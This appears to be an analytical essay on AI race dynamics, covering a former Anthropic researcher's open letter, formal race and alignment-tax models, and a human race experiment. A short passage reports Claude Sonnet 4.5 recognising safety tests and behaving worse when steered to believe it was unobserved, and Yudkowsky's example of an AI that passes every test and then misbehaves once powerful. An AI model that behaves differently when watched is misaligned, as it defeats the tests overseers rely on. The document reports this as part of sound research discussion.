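Shaya Zarkesh thinks the habit of staying ahead has changed how people at Anthropic reason. He joined in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before his open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), drew attention at the start of December 2026. In it, he accepts that the company's staff and leaders, including Amodei, sincerely want to do good, but he thinks their good intentions are part of the problem.

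Someone who believes Anthropic will use AI better than its rivals has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh describes how Anthropic gradually went from being unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, to planning to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, to seeing progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He also cites Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause commitment.

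The letter claims that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of OpenAI, because the better it thinks of OpenAI, the harder it is to justify its own speed. As in the 2013 arithmetic, displacing a rival that is nearly as careful gains little. People who have built their careers on the difference between the two companies are not well placed to judge how large it is. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, similarly said his colleagues believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves.

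Zarkesh thinks this attitude has damaged cooperation. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports his view that a company can't easily lead by example once it has alienated the people it wants to influence. He also came to see his earlier view of Altman as "far too cynical".

He also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation, its outside evaluators, the delayed training run, and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. His account is good evidence of how his colleagues argued, but weaker evidence of how Anthropic affected OpenAI, Google or China, because he asserts those effects without measuring them. Some of his new perspective also comes from conversations with employees of rival companies, who have their own reasons to find Anthropic unfair.

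Business Insider reported that Anthropic declined to comment, according to Faisal (2026) in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*. But a disclosure from Anthropic soon partly answered one of the letter's concerns. Zarkesh had praised OpenAI for publishing its pretraining loss, a closely guarded measure of how well its models predict text before later training, with no assurance that competitors would do the same. On December 4, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

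Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also listed three drawbacks of using loss to set limits on development. Zarkesh had predicted that almost any mechanism would draw reasonable objections, and had warned that Anthropic might find it hard to separate those objections from its competitive interests. Kaplan's objections may still be right, since Zarkesh himself calls pretraining loss a very rough indicator of the harm a model can do.

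### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI included people who were worried about AI, and their companies became competitors. Google invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, but did not treat language models as urgent until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The people who scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 therefore probably made the AI boom start sooner, and several of them later founded Anthropic. But they did that work at OpenAI, so it is weak evidence about the effect of starting another company.

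Anthropic did sometimes hold back. It had a version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it. But one company's restraint delayed the AI boom very little, because ChatGPT started it a few months later.

A project's lead time gives a rough idea of how much it directly sped up AI progress. If Anthropic was several months ahead with Mythos, and its rivals would have reached the same level on their own, then Anthropic brought that level forward by several months at most. Holding the model back offset part of that speedup.

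The indirect effects could be larger. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and that it helped Chinese developers through distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a better one. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic restricted the use of Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development because it feared helping developers that lacked comparable safeguards. The restriction does not reduce competitive pressure, however, and may add to the mistrust that Zarkesh describes.

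Fairly small effects on other developers could decide whether Anthropic's entry was worthwhile. The previous section put the chance of success at 37%. If a new company has a one-in-three chance of building first and a 50% chance of keeping its AI under control, the total rises to 41%, provided nothing else changes. If the extra competition makes everyone hurry and lowers each developer's chance of keeping control by five points, the total is 36%, and the company has made things slightly worse. If nobody hurries and the company's example raises its rivals' chances by five points, the total is 45%. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why Anthropic being more careful than OpenAI wouldn't be enough to show that its entry helped.

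The published loss curves can't settle the matter. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but rapidly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Competition from Anthropic might explain the change, but so might better chips, new ideas or AI's help with research. Companies also divide text into units differently, which makes their curves hard to compare, and the measure leaves out everything models gain from later training.

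Dated internal records would be much better evidence. If OpenAI and Google repeatedly raised their computing budgets or brought releases forward within weeks of an Anthropic launch, that would support Zarkesh. If they repeatedly added tests or delayed releases after Anthropic did, that would support Amodei. Both could be true, in which case the relative size of the two effects would matter.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of its training run is also a small test of how its rivals respond to a delay. They may postpone their own runs, keep to their schedules, or use the six weeks to catch up. Evaluators inside the companies could find out which, if the companies let them see the schedules.

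## What do models and experiments say about safety in a race?

If OpenAI and Google use Anthropic's six-week delay to narrow its lead, a less careful company may build the next dangerous system. Researchers have been modelling this problem since at least 2013, when three members of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked how careful a developer can be with a rival close behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

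A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose that every team's capability is public and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the rival can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The leader can then trim its own safety to get back in front, and so on. The trimming stops when the rival would rather lose:

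- If the leader's safety is s, the rival wins only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to it.
- If the rival stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e) × s to the rival.
- The rival prefers to win when s − Δ is larger than (1 − e) × s, which means when s is larger than Δ/e.

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), or 1 if the lead is larger than enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, its safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the rival minds losing more, so that enmity is 1, the same lead and technology give a safety of only 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

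Enmity measures how bad a team thinks losing is relative to disaster, so it falls if the team comes to think that disaster would be worse. A team that thinks extinction is ten times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.1, and a leader facing that team can be completely safe with a lead of only 0.1.

Sharing the prize also lowers enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the other teams value those causes as much as winning themselves, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 and, in the example, the chance of disaster drops from 80% to 60%. If the other teams think the donations are half as bad as a disaster, the chance drops only to 70%.

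### When the rival doubts the danger

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all the teams agree about the danger. The following extension, which is not in their paper, drops that assumption. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 1 − s, but the rival believes it is only a fraction β of that, or β(1 − s). The rival then values overtaking at 1 − β(1 − s + Δ) and staying behind at (1 − e)(1 − β(1 − s)). It prefers to overtake when s is larger than Δ/e − (1 − β)/β.

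There is also a floor. If the leader's safety is Δ or less, the rival can't win even with no precautions at all. The leader's safety is therefore the larger of Δ and Δ/e − (1 − β)/β, and never more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, the results are:

| Share of the danger the rival believes | Leader's safety | True chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.8 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.55 | 45% |
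| 50% | 0.2 | 80% |

If a rival discounts the danger by a fifth, the chance of disaster more than doubles, even though the leader is fully worried and still wins. If the rival discounts it by more than 37.5%, it would give up every precaution to win, and the leader's precautions fall to their lowest level. The rival's doubt then has the same effect as maximum enmity.

If enmity is 1, the rival's beliefs make no difference, because the rival would give up every precaution anyway. Persuading a rival that AI is dangerous is therefore most useful when the rival wouldn't much mind losing. This description may fit two companies in the same country better than two hostile governments.

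In two of these cases, a worried leader would do better to give up the race, if it could commit itself to complete safety. A rival that believed half the danger could then win with safety of almost 0.8, and would have no reason to go lower. Giving up would be worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 to the leader, while winning the race would be worth 0.2. Against a rival that believed 80% of the danger, giving up would be worth 0.6 and winning 0.55. But giving up would be a very bad choice against a rival that believed none of the danger.

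A team that sees no danger has no reason to take precautions, even if it has a long lead or no rivals. The model does, however, overestimate how many precautions a slightly worried leader would take. In the model, precautions only slow the leader down, so it takes as many as it can without losing the race. Real precautions also cost money, so a slightly worried company will stop adding them much sooner.

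*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) also models competitors who disagree about how hard safety is. Players buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A safety-conscious player is one who believes that safety takes a lot of computing power. Jensen and colleagues ask which player's computing power an outsider should make cheaper.

If one player is much more safety-conscious than the other, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, it is better to help the safety-conscious player. If the difference is moderate, helping that player often makes a disaster more likely, because the other player falls further behind and may cut its precautions to catch up. Very large subsidies are an exception, because they put the favoured player so far ahead that it can be safe and still win.

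Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving many examples on a computer, not by proof, so there may be exceptions. Still, the results give a donor or government a reason to ask how much more careful Anthropic is than OpenAI before helping it, since being a little more careful may not be enough.

### More competitors and more information

In the basic model, the danger also depends on how many teams compete and what they know. Armstrong and colleagues spread the teams' capabilities evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in skill matter more than skipping precautions. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

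| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster because the leader is likely to have a close rival. Ignorance can lower the risk because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has no reason to take desperate risks. But more information can also lower it. With two teams, and with μ and enmity both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if everything is public.

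In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A team that is 0.2 ahead might win 55% of the time when luck matters a great deal, and 98% of the time when it matters less.

When the model includes luck, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only if the race is very decisive. Otherwise, the information does more good than harm, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein, who later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

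It is hard to say which kind of race AI companies are in. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one, which fits the way companies now scale up and retrain similar models. That would be a reason to worry when companies publish their training results, as OpenAI and Anthropic recently did. But a race to superintelligence may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, in which case luck matters more.

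### Does cheaper safety make AI safer?

Many alignment researchers hope to help by lowering the alignment tax. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, describes how this could fail. In its example, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. A few years later, the systems on the market are as dangerous as before, because the companies have used the improvement to build more powerful ones. Economists call this risk compensation. Another example is people driving faster because they are wearing a seatbelt.

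A simple example with invented numbers, based on a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, shows how competition can cancel the whole benefit of better safety methods. Each of two competing companies has a chance of winning equal to its share of their combined performance. The winner's risk of causing a disaster is its performance divided by the quality of its safety methods. For each company, losing is as bad as a disaster.

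If the quality is 3, each company does best by choosing a performance of 1, so the risk is one in three. If researchers double the quality to 6, each company does best by doubling its performance to 2, which makes the products better but leaves the risk at one in three.

The result changes if companies can't increase performance beyond some limit. Suppose the limit is 1.5. Raising the quality from 3 to 4.5 still does nothing for safety, because the companies can raise their performance to match. At a quality of 6 the risk falls to 25%, and at 12 it falls to 12.5%. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may help most when companies are not safety-conscious. Such companies already push performance as far as they can, so they can't use the improvement to increase it further.

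This good news about unconcerned leaders depends on two conditions. The leader must use the new safety method, which the model assumes, and the method must leave the limit on performance unchanged. InstructGPT's training made the language model both better behaved and more useful, and a method like that may lead to more powerful products. In rare cases, a safety improvement can increase the total risk, although Modeling Cooperation thinks the assumptions this requires are unlikely to hold in practice.

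In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, the risk does fall when precautions slow development less. If they slow it half as much, the score becomes c − s/2 and the leader can be twice as safe for the same loss of speed. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. This is because the rival gains less by skipping precautions.

So the effect depends on what the safety work makes easier. If it cuts a month of testing to a day, a rival gains little by skipping the test. If it makes a powerful agent less likely to misbehave, a company may release one it would otherwise have held back. Some methods will do both, and we would need evidence about companies' release decisions to tell which effect is larger.

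In the model of Jensen and colleagues, cheaper computing power lets companies buy more safety and more performance, but better performance makes safety harder. A company can therefore double the computing power it uses for safety and still become more dangerous. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and that a company doubles both amounts. The odds of avoiding disaster then rise by 19% if each 1% gain in performance lowers them by 0.5%, but fall by 29% if each 1% gain lowers them by 2%.

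### Racing at a loss

David Tan, a finance researcher, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) that companies might not stop racing, however bad the possible disaster is. His model, first circulated in December 2025, compares the payoffs of two players when one of them deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work.

The AI is safe with probability π, is worth V if it is safe, and costs I to deploy. A disaster costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

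- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

Both players bear the expected harm from a disaster, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better whenever V is larger than I/π, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is larger than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region" because each player deploys there even though it expects to lose.

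For example, suppose that the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, a value of 25 and a cost of 10, and that a disaster would reduce each player's payoff by 100. The leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 20, so both would rather lead. If a disaster would reduce payoffs by 1,000 instead, they expect to lose 190 and 200, so leading is still better by 10 and the incentive to lead is unchanged. The upper end of the suicide region, which starts at a value of 12.5 in both cases, rises from 37.5 to 262.5.

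Beliefs about who is more careful can make this worse. If a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 70%, leading also reduces its expected loss by a tenth of D. With D at 100, that reduction offsets the whole cost of deployment, and the player will deploy any AI with a positive value. Tan calls this the saviour premium and gives Anthropic's strategy as one example. Amodei rejects that reading, but Zarkesh's account of his colleagues' reasoning fits Tan's well.

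The weak point in Tan's argument is the follower's payoff. If neither player deploys, both get 0, which is better than losing 10. Tan leaves this possibility out because he is describing a race already under way, in which each player expects the other to deploy regardless. A player with good reason to expect otherwise should wait.

For the size of the disaster to cancel out, the disaster must also be equally likely whoever deploys. If waiting gave the rival time to make its AI 90% safe instead of 80%, the size would matter again. Leading would then be worthwhile only when V was above 25, or above 137.5 if the disaster caused a loss of 1,000. Size matters for the same reason in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a team that is behind can win only by making its AI more dangerous than the leader's.

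Tan acknowledges other simplifications in his model. It has only two players, who would suffer equally from a disaster and can't decide how much to spend on safety research. He also predicts that smaller disasters won't stop the race, because the prize for winning will remain. The Hugging Face break-in fits this prediction so far, since OpenAI was still releasing flagship models in November.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that once there are more than a certain number of companies, reaching AGI has a negative expected value and they race anyway. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety, and each one spends a larger share on speed when it has more competitors. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and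 hope to win.

Giving every company more resources speeds up development, and it makes the resulting AI less risky if there are few companies but riskier if there are many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Tan about one company slowing down on its own. If the company can convince its rivals that it has committed to caution, they should slow down too, because they don't need to move as fast to beat it.

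### When companies would rather pause

A company in Tan's model makes one decision it can't take back, but real companies can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modeled this behavior in September, after Amodei called for a slowdown.

Two companies choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Meanwhile, safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced company is beyond what safety research can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits, and the risk grows with the gap. Fudenberg and Koh find three possibilities:

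- If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they study.
- If it is moderate, both racing and pacing are stable, so what each company expects of the other matters.
- If it is high, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

A company that cares only about profit may therefore slow down if the danger is large enough. For example, suppose two companies' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both slowed to keep pace with safety research. Pacing is better for both when racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above roughly 10%. Pacing can also be stable above that level of risk, because a company that falls behind starts racing at once, so its rival can't build up a lead.

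In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is behind always races, even when pacing works, because the risk depends only on the most advanced system. The leader pauses until its rival or safety research catches up. So if OpenAI or Google used Anthropic's six-week delay to close the gap, that would not prove that pacing had failed. A better test is whether they slow down once they catch up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can hide a new AI system for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information was mostly harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model because each team made a single choice, but companies that can respond to each other need to see what their rivals are doing.

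Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies agree about the risk. A leader that thinks the risk is low will race, even if the real risk is high. Their result is therefore encouraging when both companies are worried, but much less so when the leader is unconcerned.

The refusal to pause may also come from the competitor that is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both countries pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they think it would be much less bad. In between, there are cases where each will pause only if it trusts the other, and cases that Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", where the leader pauses and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

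Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper argues that such a ban could be in each country's interest. That follows from the model if countries fear a catastrophe enough, but we can't learn from the model whether they do. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a country that is behind won't always gamble on the risky technology. If the two countries are only moderately hostile, or if the one behind is not very capable, it doesn't use the technology unless it catches up.

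### What people did in a race game

These models describe what rational players would do, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and the main analysis used 338.

Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary technology company. In every round, they chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned more money straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and if the players were tied, they split the prize.

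A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. For a player who chose it in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

People in all three groups often chose unsafe development, which isn't surprising given how strongly the payoffs favored it. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, two players who are always safe earn 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player has a 10% chance of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, and can expect about 99 units.

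Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60% (a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations). Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation. The regression results and the discussion indicate more unsafe choices when the risk was lower, but one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

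The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. After an opponent chose unsafe development, a player's odds of choosing it too were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. A player who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would then choose it about 65% to 70% of the time.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just made safe choices, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). When the player had just made an unsafe choice, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them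 as cause and effect.

The experiment somewhat supports the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors. It can't show that competition causes carelessness, because every participant had a competitor. It also leaves out the shared danger central to the AI debate, since an unsafe choice could ruin only the player who made it. A company's directors, with months to decide and regulators watching, may also behave differently from strangers playing for small sums online.

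A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), had leading AI models play the same game and extended it to more than two companies. The models tended towards extreme strategies, while people's choices varied more. AI models are therefore a poor substitute for people in this kind of research.

An experiment would be more useful for studying unconcerned leaders if one player's unsafe choices could wipe out both players' earnings and the two players were given different evidence about how likely that was. Researchers could then see whether a worried player slows down, hurries to stay ahead, or lets the other win.

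## Would a leader use a solution that someone else had found?

Most of the race models assume that a company can use any existing safety method, and will do so if the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. In October 2013, five people met to discuss MIRI's strategy and argued about whether a real AI project would behave that way. They were Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, MIRI's executive director Luke Muehlhauser, and two Stanford researchers, the computer science student Jacob Steinhardt and the biophysicist Dario Amodei (MIRI, 2014). Amodei and Karnofsky are now at Anthropic.

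Yudkowsky had little hope of helping a project that hadn't worried about safety from the start. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he imagined approaching a random AI project 30 years later, just before it destroys the world, with results that would make its AI safe. He thought a safety team might take useful parts from somebody else's system but probably couldn't fit a safe design on top of all of it. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design differently from the beginning because they need guarantees about how it will behave.

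Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety research people have done, the later in development a team can add the results. Building safety in from the start needs the least research but the most outreach, because somebody has to persuade the developers before they begin. Unconcerned developers are hard to persuade early, so a group that expects such developers to lead should do more research and look for methods that can be added late.

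Safety solutions differ in how much of its work a company would have to redo to use them. It can add a filter for dangerous answers to a finished model, but it can teach a model a set of principles only while training it. It would have had to start again to use the kind of AI that MIRI was looking for from 2017, which would not have relied on gradient descent.

The participants also disagreed about whether developers would become more serious. Steinhardt thought companies had good commercial reasons to build AI that could learn what people want. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in 30 years. Less than ten years later, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's judgements of its answers. But Yudkowsky had said that companies would probably solve the simpler versions of the problem, and that he doubted this would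 lead smoothly to solving the hard ones.

Amodei had suggested there might be a "watershed moment" when people agreed that advanced AI was close and began to take safety seriously. Karnofsky similarly expected people to become serious and cooperate once they recognised a technology as dangerous. Yudkowsky expected people to keep neglecting safety. He thought governments could understand asteroids, climate change and, to some extent, engineered viruses, but not nanotechnology or AI. He would have been more hopeful if he had expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters that people could plot on a chart.

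Both sides were partly right. The heads of the leading companies now call the danger serious, and the Hugging Face break-in might be an early point on Yudkowsky's chart. But Amodei wrote in 2026 that while AI still looked like an ordinary technology, it had been hard to convince most policymakers and companies that anything other than a laissez-faire attitude was needed. The seriousness he had predicted came only after the companies were already competing.

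Taking a technology seriously can also mean wanting it. Yudkowsky mentioned the physicist Leo Szilard, whose campaign to get people to take nuclear chain reactions seriously led to Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt paid attention, and the United States built the bomb.

### What adoption requires

The earlier worked example gave each stage of adoption a probability. In practice, those probabilities depend on whether the method fits the leader's systems, whether the leader can tell that it works, whether its drawbacks are tolerable, and whether someone with authority wants to use it.

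The need for a solution to fit the leaders' systems is a serious problem for anyone who thinks neural networks are especially hard to align. The leading companies have spent many billions of dollars on neural networks and are unlikely to switch to something else until it works about as well. A safety group working on another kind of AI would have to match the leaders' capabilities before they would consider its method, so it would have to join the race it was trying to avoid.

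Even a method designed for neural networks may not work on the leader's models. Outside researchers usually work with smaller models and often can't inspect the largest ones. They can show that a method works on the models they have, but the leader has to test whether it works on its next model.

Testing an AI while it is weak may not show whether it will be safe once it is powerful. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing from a barrel. If you make 1,000 draws and nothing goes wrong, you can trust the next draw from the same barrel, but the test doesn't cover a different barrel. His example was an AI that makes people happy because that is its only way of making them smile. It passes every test. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it no longer needs to make anybody happy, and it fills the world with smiley faces.

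Steinhardt and Amodei thought such an AI was implausible because an AI clever enough to make people smile would need a detailed understanding of happiness, so it would be odd for its goal to be so crude. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, but the programmers would have misunderstood what it was doing.

Yudkowsky also said that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because people could see more clearly what the AI was thinking. Amodei called this the linchpin of their disagreement. Researchers have since made progress on seeing inside models. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, reports that Anthropic can identify tens of millions of "features" inside its models, patterns that correspond to ideas people can understand. The company uses this work to check new models for deception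 before releasing them.

But the same essay gives a good reason to distrust ordinary tests. In some safety tests, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. When researchers altered a test model's internal state to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. A company could therefore adopt a method that teaches its model to behave well only in tests.

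Suppose outsiders offer a company 20 methods and only one works. A test that passes the working method and 10% of the others will pass about three methods, so each has roughly a one-in-three chance of working. If models can recognize the test and half of the bad methods pass as a result, the chance falls to about one in ten. The company would then have a reasonable excuse for ignoring most of what outsiders send it, including the method that works.

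Someone with authority also has to want the method. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought AI researchers generally looked for something that worked before trying to understand it, and used it anyway if understanding it was too hard. He had once posed a hypothetical in which a bank's neural network might reject black applicants by using information correlated with race. He said something like this later happened because the system's developers hadn't prioritized understanding how it reached its decisions. Steinhardt disagreed with the general claim because, in his experience, researchers have to understand a system to some extent just to get it working.

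Optimists about adoption argue that the heads of the leading companies have enough private doubts to use an effective method, especially if its inventors don't care who gets the credit. Sceptics reply that companies mostly develop their own safety techniques rather than search the literature for the best one. Both can be true, because a company may read about an idea, rebuild it internally and never mention its source. This would frustrate the inventors but be fine for everyone else, as long as the company understood the idea.

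### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano describes two ways to deal with the alignment tax, the extra cost of making an AI aligned: paying it and reducing it. According to LessWrong, researchers can reduce it by speeding up work on kinds of AI that are already easy to align, or by making the kinds that companies already use easier to align. The second approach avoids most of the problem of fitting a solution to the leader's systems, so it is usually better for a group with no influence over the leader's plans.

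Leike's three taxes make it easier to see which costs are worth reducing. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year (an invented figure) running its model. It adopts a safety method in which the model writes four answers instead of one on the riskiest 10% of tasks and keeps the best.

| Tax | What the company pays for | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 30% more computing to run the model | $600 million |
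| Development | Researchers, human judges and computing for training | $100 million |
| Delay | Three months without $100 million a month in profit | $300 million |
| Total | | $1 billion |

Leike used the same "four answers on 10% of tasks" example and put the tax at 40%. A commenter under *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* pointed out that it should be 30%, because the company would have produced one answer to each of those tasks anyway, so only three are extra.

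If the company's customers double their use of the model, the performance tax doubles to $1.2 billion, but the development tax stays at about $100 million. Leike thought that the work of aligning a model depended little on its size, so the development tax should also shrink relative to the cost of the model as models become more expensive. A safety group can therefore help a large company most by reducing the cost of each answer. If it found a way to pick out the 2% of tasks that needed four answers, the performance tax would fall from $600 million to $120 million, and the total would fall by almost half.

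A leader with no competitors would still have reasons not to use the solution. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* notes that a less capable model is worth less to customers even if they can't go elsewhere, and that each day of delay loses sales. The timing of the costs makes this worse. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* argues that companies often wish afterwards that they had been more careful, but beforehand they think more about a faster rival or the possibility that the precautions will prove unnecessary.

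The best real figure for a performance tax comes from Anthropic's classifiers, separate systems that detect and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. They account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. Amodei says some other companies have classifiers too, but not all do, and nothing requires a company to keep them. So a worried leader and some of its rivals pay this tax voluntarily, although it is only about half of what Leike thought might be too much for a competitive market.

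Amodei fears that this could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies would all be better off if they all kept the classifiers, but each saves money by dropping its own. He thinks legislation is ultimately the only solution to the wider problem of companies neglecting the risk that AI systems act against people's wishes.

Karnofsky is more hopeful about voluntary adoption. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he argues that a company at the frontier can develop safety measures cheap enough for others to copy, and that a small safety tax can bring very large benefits. He also rejects the idea that AI development in general is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company wishes it could slow down but feels forced to race.

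A company that sees no danger doesn't face a dilemma, because it considers its classifiers just an expense and would drop them whatever its rivals did.

People who disagree about adoption often have different sizes of tax in mind. Vivek Hebbar sorts the possibilities in a short note:

- Nobody knows how to align a very capable AI with any realistic amount of computing, or the known way needs between 100 and 10^25 times as much as an unaligned AI. Alignment is then unsolved, and it makes little sense to worry about adoption.
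- An aligned AI needs between 1% more computing and 100 times as much, and several developers are competing. Adoption is then a central problem.
- The tax is below 0.001%, so it is not a concern.
- The leading group is further ahead than the tax would set it back, and it uses its AI to end the danger before anyone catches up.

Someone who expects research to jump from the first situation to the third will see alignment as a scientific problem and may find the debate about adoption strange. If they expect it to stop at the second, they will think the work also includes getting leaders to adopt a solution. The classifiers are in the second situation, but they address people's misuse of AI, so we can't infer from them how large the tax would be for aligning a system more able than its developers.

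AI may be able to reduce the tax. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had asked AI agents to fix ten kinds of alignment failure. Their methods improved the models' scores on safety tests without making the models less capable. For deception, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. An unconcerned leader would look for a fix like this, which reduces performance little and works on a bigger model. However, a model that scores well on safety tests may still be unsafe.

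A company can accept a high cost for aligning AI that does safety research, because that AI doesn't have to compete for customers. Leike gives the example of alignment work that would cost 1% of a new model's development budget if an unaligned AI did it. If using an aligned AI adds a tax of 1,000% to that cost, the work still takes only 11% of the budget. Delay remains a problem, because a company whose safety research falls behind would have to slow down everything else. The example also assumes that the company wants the research done, and an unconcerned leader may think that even 1% is too much.

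### If someone solved it and nobody cared

In 2022 a LessWrong user asked what would happen if researchers solved AI safety the following year, Yudkowsky approved the solution, and companies ignored it. The user thought companies might ignore it because they believed human-level AI was too far away for the solution to matter, found it hard to understand, worried about losing money, or wanted to try a new idea.

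Some replies were optimistic that a leader would use the solution. Many problems with existing AI come from systems that pursue a measure of success instead of the goal it was meant to track, so a real solution would probably improve products immediately. Respected people would also recommend it, so the first project to build very capable AI would have a good chance of knowing about it. Other replies expected many people to want AI for their own advantage, regardless of the effect on everyone else. One concluded that the only realistic option was a "pivotal act", in which whoever has the first aligned AI uses it to stop anyone from building an unaligned one.

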